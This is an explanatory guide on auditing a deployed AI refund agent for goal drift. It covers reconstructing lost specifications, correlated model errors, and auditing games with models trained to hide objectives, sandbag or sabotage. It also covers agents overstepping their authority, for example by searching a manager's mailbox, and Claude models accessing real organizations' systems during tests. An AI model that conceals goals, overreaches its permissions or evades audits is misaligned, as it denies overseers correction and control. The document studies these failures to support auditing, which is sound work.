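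The auditor should also date the change at each peer, using the same method as for the refund agent, whose approvals rose in the second half of July. If approvals at the peers rose in the same two weeks, that would suggest a single event. If the rises were spread from June to September, each retailer may have switched to a new model at a different time, or the causes may be unrelated.

Replacing the original system prompt, which is now lost, could have affected only this retailer's agent, so it cannot explain the rises at the other eleven. It could still have caused this agent's rise, with the match to the others a coincidence, but a shared cause is the simpler explanation.

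None of this shows what the retailer wanted. If an update caused the rise, all twelve retailers may be paying claims they would rather refuse. Or the old model may have been too strict, and the update may have brought the agents closer to what the retailers intended. The manager's message in January about a 30-day limit is better evidence of this retailer's intent than the behavior of any number of peers. An agent that differs from all its peers may also be doing what an unusually generous retailer asked for.

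### When the peers share a fault

A majority of peers can make the same mistake. The risk is greater when they run the same model, since different prompts may do little to make their errors independent.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, one as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. Their errors were strongly correlated. Ji also rewrote the prompts, but 49 of 120 test items came out wrong under every version. The fixed rule that combined the three verdicts may explain some of these failures, but the result is still a reason not to count eleven agents on one model as eleven separate opinions.

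Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

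*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can affect a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so an auditor who relied on the majority would have rejected many correct answers.

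People's errors seem to overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Past decisions by human refund staff at several retailers might therefore be a more independent comparison than decisions by several AI agents, if those records survive.

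Shared errors often arise where instructions are unclear. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program from the same specification. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed an initial screening. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A refund policy that does not say when its 30 days begin could also cause shared errors, much as failed rebuilds in AfterVibe tended to resemble each other.

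Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. Agreement among peers is therefore useful evidence, but weaker than the number of peers suggests.

### How much eleven peers are worth

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is:

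n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompt styles) had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Nobody has measured this correlation for refund agents. If it were 0.21, the eleven peers would provide as much information as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. At 0.56, they would be equivalent to about 1.7. The effective number of peers could be lower still, because they all run the same model. The formula describes how precisely a group's average error rate can be estimated, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict how often a majority is right.

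An average correlation can also hide cases in which every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that even the models in a large and varied group can all be wrong on the same problem.

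The auditor should therefore include some peers that run other models, even if they are worse matches in other ways. Models from different families may still make similar errors. On one mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from the same family made more similar errors on one dataset but not on another.

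Mixing leading models with smaller, weaker ones made more difference. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, so the main benefit was greater independence.

An audit report should include the number of peers, the number of different models they run, and the kinds of claim on which they disagree. If all eleven peers refund boots after 45 days but an agent on another model refuses, the auditor should find out why, for example by checking which date each agent counts from, rather than side with the majority.

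## Testing a reconstruction before relying on it

The auditor now has a draft specification for the refund agent. It allows refunds for damaged goods and for change-of-mind claims made within 30 days, counted from delivery for orders under $50 and from purchase for the rest (rule C). The manager's January messages support the 30-day limit, but the split at $50 comes mainly from a pattern in the logs. The auditor should try to prove the draft wrong before anyone describes the autumn's refunds as drift. The five checks below are ordered roughly from the least effort to the most, and all their figures for the refund agent are invented.

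### Predicting evidence held back

The auditor can keep some evidence out of the reconstruction and see whether the finished draft predicts it. *Daydreaming* (2026), a study of how outsiders can copy an agent's hidden instruction files by giving it tasks, counts material as held out only if it plays no part in choosing between candidates, tuning the method or deciding when to stop. An auditor who checks the draft against held-back records, revises it and checks again on the same records has broken this rule. Someone outside the team should therefore set the records aside before work begins.

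Rule C came from claims made between mid-April and mid-July, so the auditor can test it on claims from January to mid-April. Suppose counting from delivery and counting from purchase give different answers for 40 of those earlier claims, and rule C matches the agent's decision in 37. An agent that follows its rule 90% of the time would match in about 36, so rule C passes. If it had matched only 25, the original pattern would probably have been luck.

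Passing this test shows only that the auditor has understood what the agent did. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used twelve public sets of agent logs to build simple maps of which action can follow which, such as a search followed by an edit. Maps built from 80% of each set accounted for nearly every step in the other 20%. On the datasets tested, they also rejected at least 99.9% of sequences with the steps shuffled, so they weren't loose enough to fit anything. But the logs included failed runs as well as successful ones, so the maps describe the agents' mistakes along with their correct work.

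Evidence of intent is therefore more useful than logs to hold back for testing. Of the support staff's 400 ratings from the spring, for example, the 100 held back might be those about change-of-mind claims. The draft fails if it approves many refunds that the staff marked as wrong. A pass is weak evidence when few records survive. A draft that gets 70% of cases right would predict all of three records correctly about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but all of eight records only about 6% of the time.

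### Reconstructing from separate records

Two teams can also write specifications without seeing each other's records or drafts. One team might get the January chat thread and the tickets, and the other the launch tests, the tool permissions and interviews with support staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar separation between the people who build safeguards against misuse and the people who try to break those safeguards, to reduce "the risk of shared blind spots".

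Extra auditors find more flaws. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), AI models searched for known flaws in BIXBench, a set of test tasks for AI agents. Gemini 3.0 Flash alone exactly identified 45.8% of the flaws, while the pooled findings of five models covered 83.3%. Counting partial matches raised the pooled figure to 95.8%, but none of the five models found the remaining 4.2%.

The kind of record also affects how much to trust each team. In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model work out the business rules for airline, retail and telecom service agents in a public benchmark. The model used the agents' tool definitions, their system prompts and its own knowledge of such businesses. People then checked the 551 resulting rules. They judged all the rules from tool definitions correct, along with 91.2% of those from system prompts and 80.6% of those inferred from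 general knowledge.

The retailer's auditor should expect more errors than that among inferred rules. Quan and colleagues used the system prompt to discard rules that relied on concepts the agent's environment didn't define. The auditor can't run that check because the refund agent's original prompt is lost.

To compare the two drafts, each team can apply its own to the same 100 logged claims. Raw agreement is misleading if both teams approve most claims, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Quan and colleagues used to compare their human judges, corrects for this:

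κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the teams agree on 90 of 100 claims and each approves 80, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The ten disputed claims matter more than the score. If they are all about when the 30 days begin, the evidence does not settle that rule, and neither team should present its version as established. Close agreement is reassuring only if the teams' records have separate origins and the teams do not use the same language model to fill the gaps.

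### Trying a deliberately wrong specification

A reconstruction can pass a test that almost any specification would pass. To check for this, the auditor can run the same test on a specification that dated evidence rules out, which serves the same purpose as AfterVibe's negative controls. For the refund agent, the auditor could use a specification with a 60-day limit, because the manager's January correction contradicts it.

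Suppose the draft matches the staff's judgment on 88 of the 100 held-back ratings, and the 60-day version matches 85. The two specifications differ on only nine claims. The draft is right on six of those and the 60-day version on three. Coin tosses would get at least six of the nine right about 25% of the time, so these ratings don't adequately test the draft's time limit, which may still be correct. The auditor needs more rated claims from customers who wrote 30 to 60 days after buying.

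Vague specifications are especially likely to pass. "The retailer wanted happy customers", for example, would fit nearly any refund decision. A similar problem appears in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained copies of models with hidden behaviors and scored how often each copy admitted to its behavior. As a control, they trained a copy of a model with nothing hidden and compared its answers with descriptions of 14 behaviors. For 12 of them, at most 1.5% of the answers counted as admissions. For the other two, seeking users' emotional attachment and promoting itself, the figure was 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, the model often made one up about keeping users engaged, which partly fit both descriptions.

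### Asking for rulings on disputed cases

The people responsible for the agent can answer some questions that can't be answered from the records. It is better to ask them about single cases where the candidate specifications conflict than to ask them to approve a whole draft, because a busy manager may sign a reasonable-looking document without noticing what it implies. Even one draft can supply such cases, since it can be applied in different ways. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, two ways of applying the same list of principles gave different results on more than a quarter of choices.

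Quan and colleagues offer a useful format in which each rule states a situation (Given), a request (When) and the required response (Then). In their airline example, a passenger may cancel a booking on any of four grounds, so a test of the prohibition on other cancellations must use a passenger who meets none of them. Similarly, a test of the 30-day refund limit must not involve damaged goods, because the damage might justify a refund regardless of the limit.

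The auditor might put this case to the manager: "A customer bought $80 boots 35 days ago, received them 28 days ago and has changed their mind. Should the agent have given a refund in January?" Rule C requires a refusal, while a rule that always counts from delivery requires a refund. The manager shouldn't know which draft gives which answer or what the agent did. The list of cases should also include some undisputed ones and a few repeated in different words.

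Several results would count against the draft or the rulings:

- The manager rejects every candidate's answer, which suggests a missing rule.
- The manager gives different answers to the same case in different words, which suggests guesswork.
- Two responsible people disagree, so there may never have been a single intention.
- A ruling contradicts a dated message, in which case the message is better evidence of what the person wanted at the time.

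Even consistent rulings, like a policy written in October, support a finding about January only if older records point the same way.

### Rehearsing where the specification exists

The most demanding check tests the team's whole method on another deployment that has a complete written specification. An organizer removes the specification and everything that quotes it, then gives the team the kinds of record that survive for the refund agent. The team reconstructs the specification and uses it to judge which periods contain drift. The organizer then compares the reconstruction and the drift findings with the original specification.

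The test should compare decisions rather than wording. *Daydreaming* includes a proof that if two equally likely instruction files always lead to the same visible results, no method can identify the right one more than half the time. It should also cover whole conversations. Quan and colleagues found that in about 60% of the test runs where an agent broke a business rule, the violation left no trace in the database's final state.

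The method fails the rehearsal if its specification leaves out prohibitions or if it labels ordinary behavior as drift. One rehearsal can reveal a serious weakness, but estimating how often the method is right takes many.

No published study appears to have done this with deployed AI systems. Zhang and colleagues recovered the hidden prompts of real chatbots, but they scored the wording and did not judge drift.

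The closest experiment used games. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, hid 75 programs that play five different games and asked twelve AI models to reconstruct them as working code. The models watched each program play, and could also write opponents designed to provoke informative moves. The researchers then ran the reconstruction and the original on the same held-out game positions and measured the average distance D between their moves, from 0 for identical to 1. The score is the share of the initial distance that the model removed:

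Δ = 1 − D_best / D_start

D_start is the distance for a simple starter program, and D_best is the lowest distance the model reached in five rounds. GPT-5 removed 71.9% of the distance, and the weakest model removed 33.8%. Designing opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but mainly for the stronger models. More reasoning and better software around the model also helped, together cutting GPT-5.5's average remaining distance from 0.15 to 0.08.

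These scores probably overstate how well reconstruction would work in an audit. They count each model's best round, but 16% to 55% of reconstructions, depending on the model, ended up worse than an earlier version. The hidden programs were also fixed and did not react to being studied. Most importantly, the scoring treated whatever the program did as correct, so a reconstruction that accurately copied a mistake still got full marks.

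### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Auditing games come closer to the problem of finding a fault. One team gives a model a fault, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models (the automated graders that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

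Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how AI investigators later attempted the same puzzle. Training-data search and tools for reading the model's internal workings were again key to success. A single investigator solved the puzzle 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this puzzle to develop the investigators, so they may do worse on other puzzles. A retailer that rents its model from a developer, like the team that failed, lacks access to the training data and the model's internal workings.

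Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (February 2026), because one model can't show how well audits work in general. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as inventing citations on AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

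Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. They repeated the audit 16 times for every model and set of tools, counting it as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

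The average combines very different results for different training methods. Some models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. On the models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of audits, depending on how the models had learned not to confess. Since the four groups are equal in size, the tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, where training on conversations was followed by a method that penalized confessions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

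Extra information sometimes made the investigator less successful. Summaries from Petri, a tool that automatically probes a model in many scenarios, lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. They helped the investigator recognize models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but made it miss more often a behavior it usually found with chat alone (37 of 64, down from 60). In other cases the investigator misread the right evidence. Some summaries directly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator reported flattery instead.

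### Why real audits are harder

AuditBench's investigators knew that each model contained a planted behavior, whereas the finance team doesn't know whether the refund agent has a fault. The investigators also had the advantage of ten guesses. If an auditor gave the retailer ten possible explanations, one of them correct, the retailer would still have to find out which one. Because every AuditBench model had a planted behavior, the success rates do not show how often the investigators would wrongly report one in a normal model.

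Investigators in some other studies knew even more. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), they knew they were looking for a bias towards something, but not towards what. Such hints can determine whether an audit succeeds. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that a set of standard questioning techniques never exposed a model's secret loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favored.

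The planted behaviors may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves traces that could make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually. Other planted behaviors may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench. Only seven showed their behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the unmodified model. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be the weak behavior rather than a mistake by the auditor.

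Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known behaviors as examples to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of audits, barely above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a replica of the model from the 2025 game. With the add-on, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with two without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. An auditor could similarly list many odd refund decisions without finding the rule that connects them.

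Direct questions also revealed hidden behaviors more often in Prasanna and colleagues' copies of AuditBench models than in the originals. An AI auditor given three of a copy's answers identified at least the topic of the hidden behavior 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the originals. The gain was much smaller when the copy started from a different base model than the original, so a deployer without access to the same base model would benefit less.

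Some tests have included normal models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor reports on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but thought the two normal models were suspicious enough to need follow-up. Without the auditor, the automated system flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging the results of thousands of conversations hid them. An auditor of the refund agent should likewise read the most suspicious conversations rather than rely on the average.

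Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform, acknowledges a similar limit. The test used ten models and one team of auditors, who could not repeat the game once they knew the answers. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming.

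### What a flag is worth

Without a rehearsal, nobody knows how often a reconstructed specification gives a false alarm. Suppose, for example, that 20% of agents like this one have drifted, and that a correct reconstruction flags 80% of the drifted agents and 15% of the others. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the reconstruction is wrong, and that a wrong one flags half of the drifted agents and half of the others.

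With the 30% chance of error, the probability of a flag is:

- for an agent that has drifted, 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%
- for an agent that has not, 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 50% = 25.5%

The table applies these rates to 1,000 agents.

| | Reconstruction certainly correct | 30% chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted and flagged (of 200) | 160 | 142 |
| Not drifted but flagged (of 800) | 120 | 204 |
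| Chance that a flagged agent has drifted | 160 / 280 = 57% | 142 / 346 = 41% |
| Chance that an unflagged agent has drifted | 40 / 720 = 6% | 58 / 654 = 9% |

Agents that have not drifted are four times as common as those that have, so even if the reconstruction is correct, a flag is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If the reconstruction is in doubt, a flag is more likely than not to be a false alarm. The flag still raises the chance of drift from 20% to 41%, which justifies investigating further but not reporting drift.

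Passing a check improves these odds if a wrong reconstruction would probably have failed it. Suppose a correct reconstruction passes 90% of the time and a wrong one passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the reconstruction is wrong falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%, and the chance that a flag indicates drift is then 50%. If a wrong reconstruction passed as often as a correct one, as the 60-day limit nearly did, the chance that the reconstruction is wrong would stay at 30%.

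Repeated flags from one reconstruction are weaker evidence of drift than they seem, because one mistake in the specification can cause all of them. Suppose the auditor checks two separate samples of an agent's decisions and both raise a flag. If the reconstruction were certainly correct and its errors on the two samples were independent, the chance of drift would be 88%. With a 30% chance that the reconstruction is wrong, the chance of drift falls to 59%. For example, if the manager meant the 30 days to run from delivery on every order, an auditor who counts from purchase on the larger orders will find the same false violation in every month of the logs.

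## Deciding whether a departure is goal drift or misalignment

Suppose the draft specification passes its tests, and the refund agent still pays claims that the specification forbids. The agent's goal may have changed, but more ordinary causes can produce the same refunds, and most of those causes are easier to test for.

### Rival explanations and their tests

The results in the last column are invented.

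| Explanation | Test | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Compare like with like, or replay old requests | The present agent also approves more of the spring's claims, so new inputs are not the main cause |
| Harness fault | Check tool results and settings against their sources | The order system gave the right dates in all 50 cases checked |
| Model update | Rerun with the previous model version and change nothing else | Approvals of late claims fall most of the way back |
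| Unannounced decision | Search dated records, and ask everyone who could have changed the agent | No record of one; the employee who edited the prompt remembers wanting a friendlier tone |
| Lost context | Inspect the exact text the model had when it decided | The current prompt contains no time limit |
| Wrong reconstruction | Recalculate under every version that the evidence allows | Late approvals rise under all of them |
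| Changed goal | Find situations where the suspected goal and the assigned one call for different actions | No sign that the agent is seeking good reviews |

More than one explanation can be true. A model update may do no harm until it meets a vague prompt, for example.

Observers cannot tell from behavior alone whether somebody decided on a change without announcing it. A change that somebody intended can look like a fault to everyone else, as with Claude Code's lower default effort. The employee's recollection is also weak evidence unless an older message supports it.

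An agent can lose context while it is working, because the harness often replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this step, called context compaction, silently removes some of the agent's rules. Compaction tends to keep the general prohibitions that safety benchmarks test and lose softer rules that apply to one deployment, such as a refund limit. The paper treats this as a property of the harness, since a stronger model helps only if its summaries keep the rules. Most refund conversations are too short for compaction, but an agent that keeps notes between conversations could lose a limit in a similar way.

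An agent can also go wrong while the rule is still in its context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from later context, from binding drift, in which the model has the intention but no longer connects it to the right object. For example, a refund agent with binding drift might apply the correct limit to the wrong order when a customer has two. Restoring a missing rule would not fix this error, and a single drift score cannot distinguish the two kinds of drift.

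A single bad decision may be due to chance. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* separates one-off errors from those with a lasting cause, such as a misleading document that the agent will read again. A one-off error is unlikely to recur if the auditor reruns the task from a point before it.

### Rerunning the refund agent's decisions

The staff's earlier check against a 30-day limit gives a rough measure of the problem. Late claims are those the agent wrongly approved plus those it rightly refused. The agent approved 56 of 721 late change-of-mind claims (8%) in the first period and 132 of 550 (24%) in the second.

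To find out why, the auditor takes 200 late claims from after July, all of which fall outside every version of the reconstructed limit. Suppose the current prompt tells the agent to "be fair about late returns" and gives no number. The auditor disconnects the payment tool and reruns the claims several times, changing one thing each time. The results are again invented.

| Change | Late claims approved |
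|---|---|
| None | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Previous model version | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Prompt states the 30-day limit | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Prompt says that customers cannot rate the conversation | 46 of 200 (23%) |

The previous version approves about as many late claims as the agent did in the spring, so the model update explains most of the rise. The similar rise at the eleven peers fits this explanation. The new version nearly always applies the limit when the prompt states it, so the update most likely changed how the model interprets a vague instruction.

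The fourth row tests whether the agent paid late claims to win good reviews. If so, it would have had less reason to pay them when no review could follow, but approvals hardly changed. With 200 claims in each condition, the auditor could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so a smaller effect is still possible.

Nobody can test a suspicion of goal drift until somebody proposes a specific new goal like this one, because "the agent's goal has changed" is compatible with any pattern of refunds.

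### How researchers measure goal drift when they know the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt assigned each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The researchers then pressured the agent towards a competing goal, such as maximizing profit, through news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly ordered it to change goals.

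In a second kind of test, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. The agent had to detect on its own when to switch back.

Arike and colleagues sorted the stocks into those that suited the assigned goal and those that suited the competing one. They compared each test run with a baseline run, in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier holdings. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suiting its assigned goal, and ψ the share of its final portfolio in stocks suiting the other goal. The two scores are:

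- drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if that is negative
- drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline), or 0 if that is negative

If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score for action is 0.2. The score for inaction applies only to the second kind of test, where the agent should sell the stocks it bought during the temporary phase.

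All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. Their action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced drift significantly. In the second kind of test, drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for action in 240 runs, but it failed to sell some of its old stocks.

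Scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. An audit that counts only wrong payments could miss that a refund agent had stopped passing suspicious claims to staff.

The researchers also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of these messages. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their past output, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

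The drift scores measure departure from the assigned goal, so a high score can come from confusion. For example, an agent that copied the random strings would be unable to trade and would get the highest possible score without having adopted another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models under the same pressure in a 30-step run of the simulation. All except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

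All the models in that test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may partly reflect details of that run. They also depend on the task, since most agents recovered fully from the drift they inherited when they had to order a queue of emergency room patients instead.

Some of the apparent drift came from the prompt. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal when the prompt didn't state that its budget included stocks it already held, but followed the goal consistently when the prompt did. The refund agent's instruction to "be fair about late returns" could cause similar apparent drift.

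If an agent keeps a memory of its past work, earlier drift could carry over into later work. For example, if the refund agent's notes record a month of mistaken refunds, the agent may use them as a model the next month, even after someone corrects the prompt. The auditor can check for this by clearing the memory and rerunning the same claims.

### What remains measurable if the goal is deleted

Each of these scores depends on knowing the goal. Menon and colleagues calculate drift at each step as:

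D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

Here A is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in the other stocks, and T is the total budget. If A is 90, M is 10 and T is 100, then D is 0.1. Without the prompt, an auditor could not tell which group of stocks was A. Swapping the labels gives a D of 0.9, so the same portfolio could show almost perfect obedience or almost complete drift.

| Measure | What an auditor could still do without the goal |
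|---|---|
| Share of money in each group of stocks | Calculate it, after guessing that emissions are the right basis for grouping |
| Change in that share over time | Calculate its size, but not whether it was towards or away from the goal |
| Comparison with a baseline run | Use early logs instead, since a true baseline run needs the original prompt |
| Score at a single step | Narrow it to two values, D and 1 − D |
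| The agent's own account of its goal | Collect it at two times and compare, but not mark it right or wrong |

What survives is mostly evidence of behavioral change.

The agent's own account of its goal deserves little weight. Menon and colleagues found several models that named the right goal and failed to pursue it, so if the refund agent says that it enforces a 30-day limit, the auditor still has to check whether it does. Asking the agent about its goal seems worthwhile, though, because in the 2025 experiments models that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal.

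### Why motives are hard to read from trajectories

When the rerun results are unclear, the agent's logged reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motive, as Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They built 648 tasks that an agent could complete either properly or by a tempting shortcut that exceeded its authority. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. They use "drift" to mean overstepping within a single task, not a change over months.

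Among the 13 models tested, the more capable ones overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

The agents' violations were fairly easy to detect, because a program compared each tool call with a list of violations. The reasons for them were much harder to establish. Three AI judges read 600 trajectories that contained a violation and labelled the reason for the failure. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.085.

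Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two judges. Observed agreement is the average share of pairs of judges who chose the same label, and chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall frequency. If the judges used each of four possible reasons equally often, chance agreement would be 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a kappa of 0.085 would mean that two judges agreed about 31% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance.

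A low kappa can also occur when judges nearly always agree. The same judges labelled whether each violation helped with the task. They agreed 92.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.045 because nearly all the labels were the same, which put chance agreement at about 92%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.921.

Cao and colleagues report neither raw agreement nor AC1 for the failure reasons, so an uneven distribution of labels may also explain part of that low kappa. They do not regard the labels as a validated account of what the models intended, and they did not compare the judges with people. An auditor who has several people label motives should therefore publish kappa, raw agreement, and the frequency of each label.

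Knowing that a fault exists doesn't solve the problem, as AuditBench's investigators found.

It helps to establish what the agent understood before considering its motives. *AM-Bench* (2026) applies four yes-or-no questions to an agent's written reasoning: whether the agent noticed the threat it faced, noticed an opportunity to misbehave, recognized that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. For the refund agent, the auditor could ask whether it worked out the order's age, noticed that the claim was late, and recognized that it should refuse. If the agent never worked out the order's age, the auditor does not need a motive to explain why it paid late claims.

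*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents in which AI systems may have pursued hidden aims, used an AI classifier instructed to treat uncertain cases as ordinary errors. The paper acknowledges that there is no sharp distinction between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal, and that error becomes a less plausible explanation for some behavior as models improve. The assumption is a sensible starting point for an audit, but the auditor should test it.

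### How reruns revised Anthropic's first explanation

In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly because the models' written reasoning usually described the systems they reached as part of the exercise. On that account, the models were doing their assigned task but wrongly believed that those systems were part of it.

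In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. Its researchers had restarted the logged runs from chosen points, edited the evidence shown to the model, and observed what it did next.

| Model | Change to the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real system in 69% of reruns |
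| | Clearer signs that the company was real | 67% |
| | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | Took the harmful step in about 45% of reruns |
| | Clearer signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | An unambiguous statement that it was real | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
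| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| | Company name replaced with a fictional one | 0% |
| | Reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | 100% |

If a false belief fully explained Mythos 5's behavior, evidence against that belief should have reduced the harmful actions. When there were clearer signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful actions just as often. The belief still had some role, because an unambiguous statement that the target was real did stop the original plan.

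Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and assumed that the exercise authorized the attack, so its behavior changed in response to evidence about authorization rather than evidence about whether the company was real. Similar logs can therefore have different causes, which an auditor might discover only by changing one condition at a time.

The internal research model had recognized a real company and stopped, which Anthropic took in July as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. The reruns weakened this conclusion too, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. The original run was a single sample of what the agent might do, so its outcome may have been luck.

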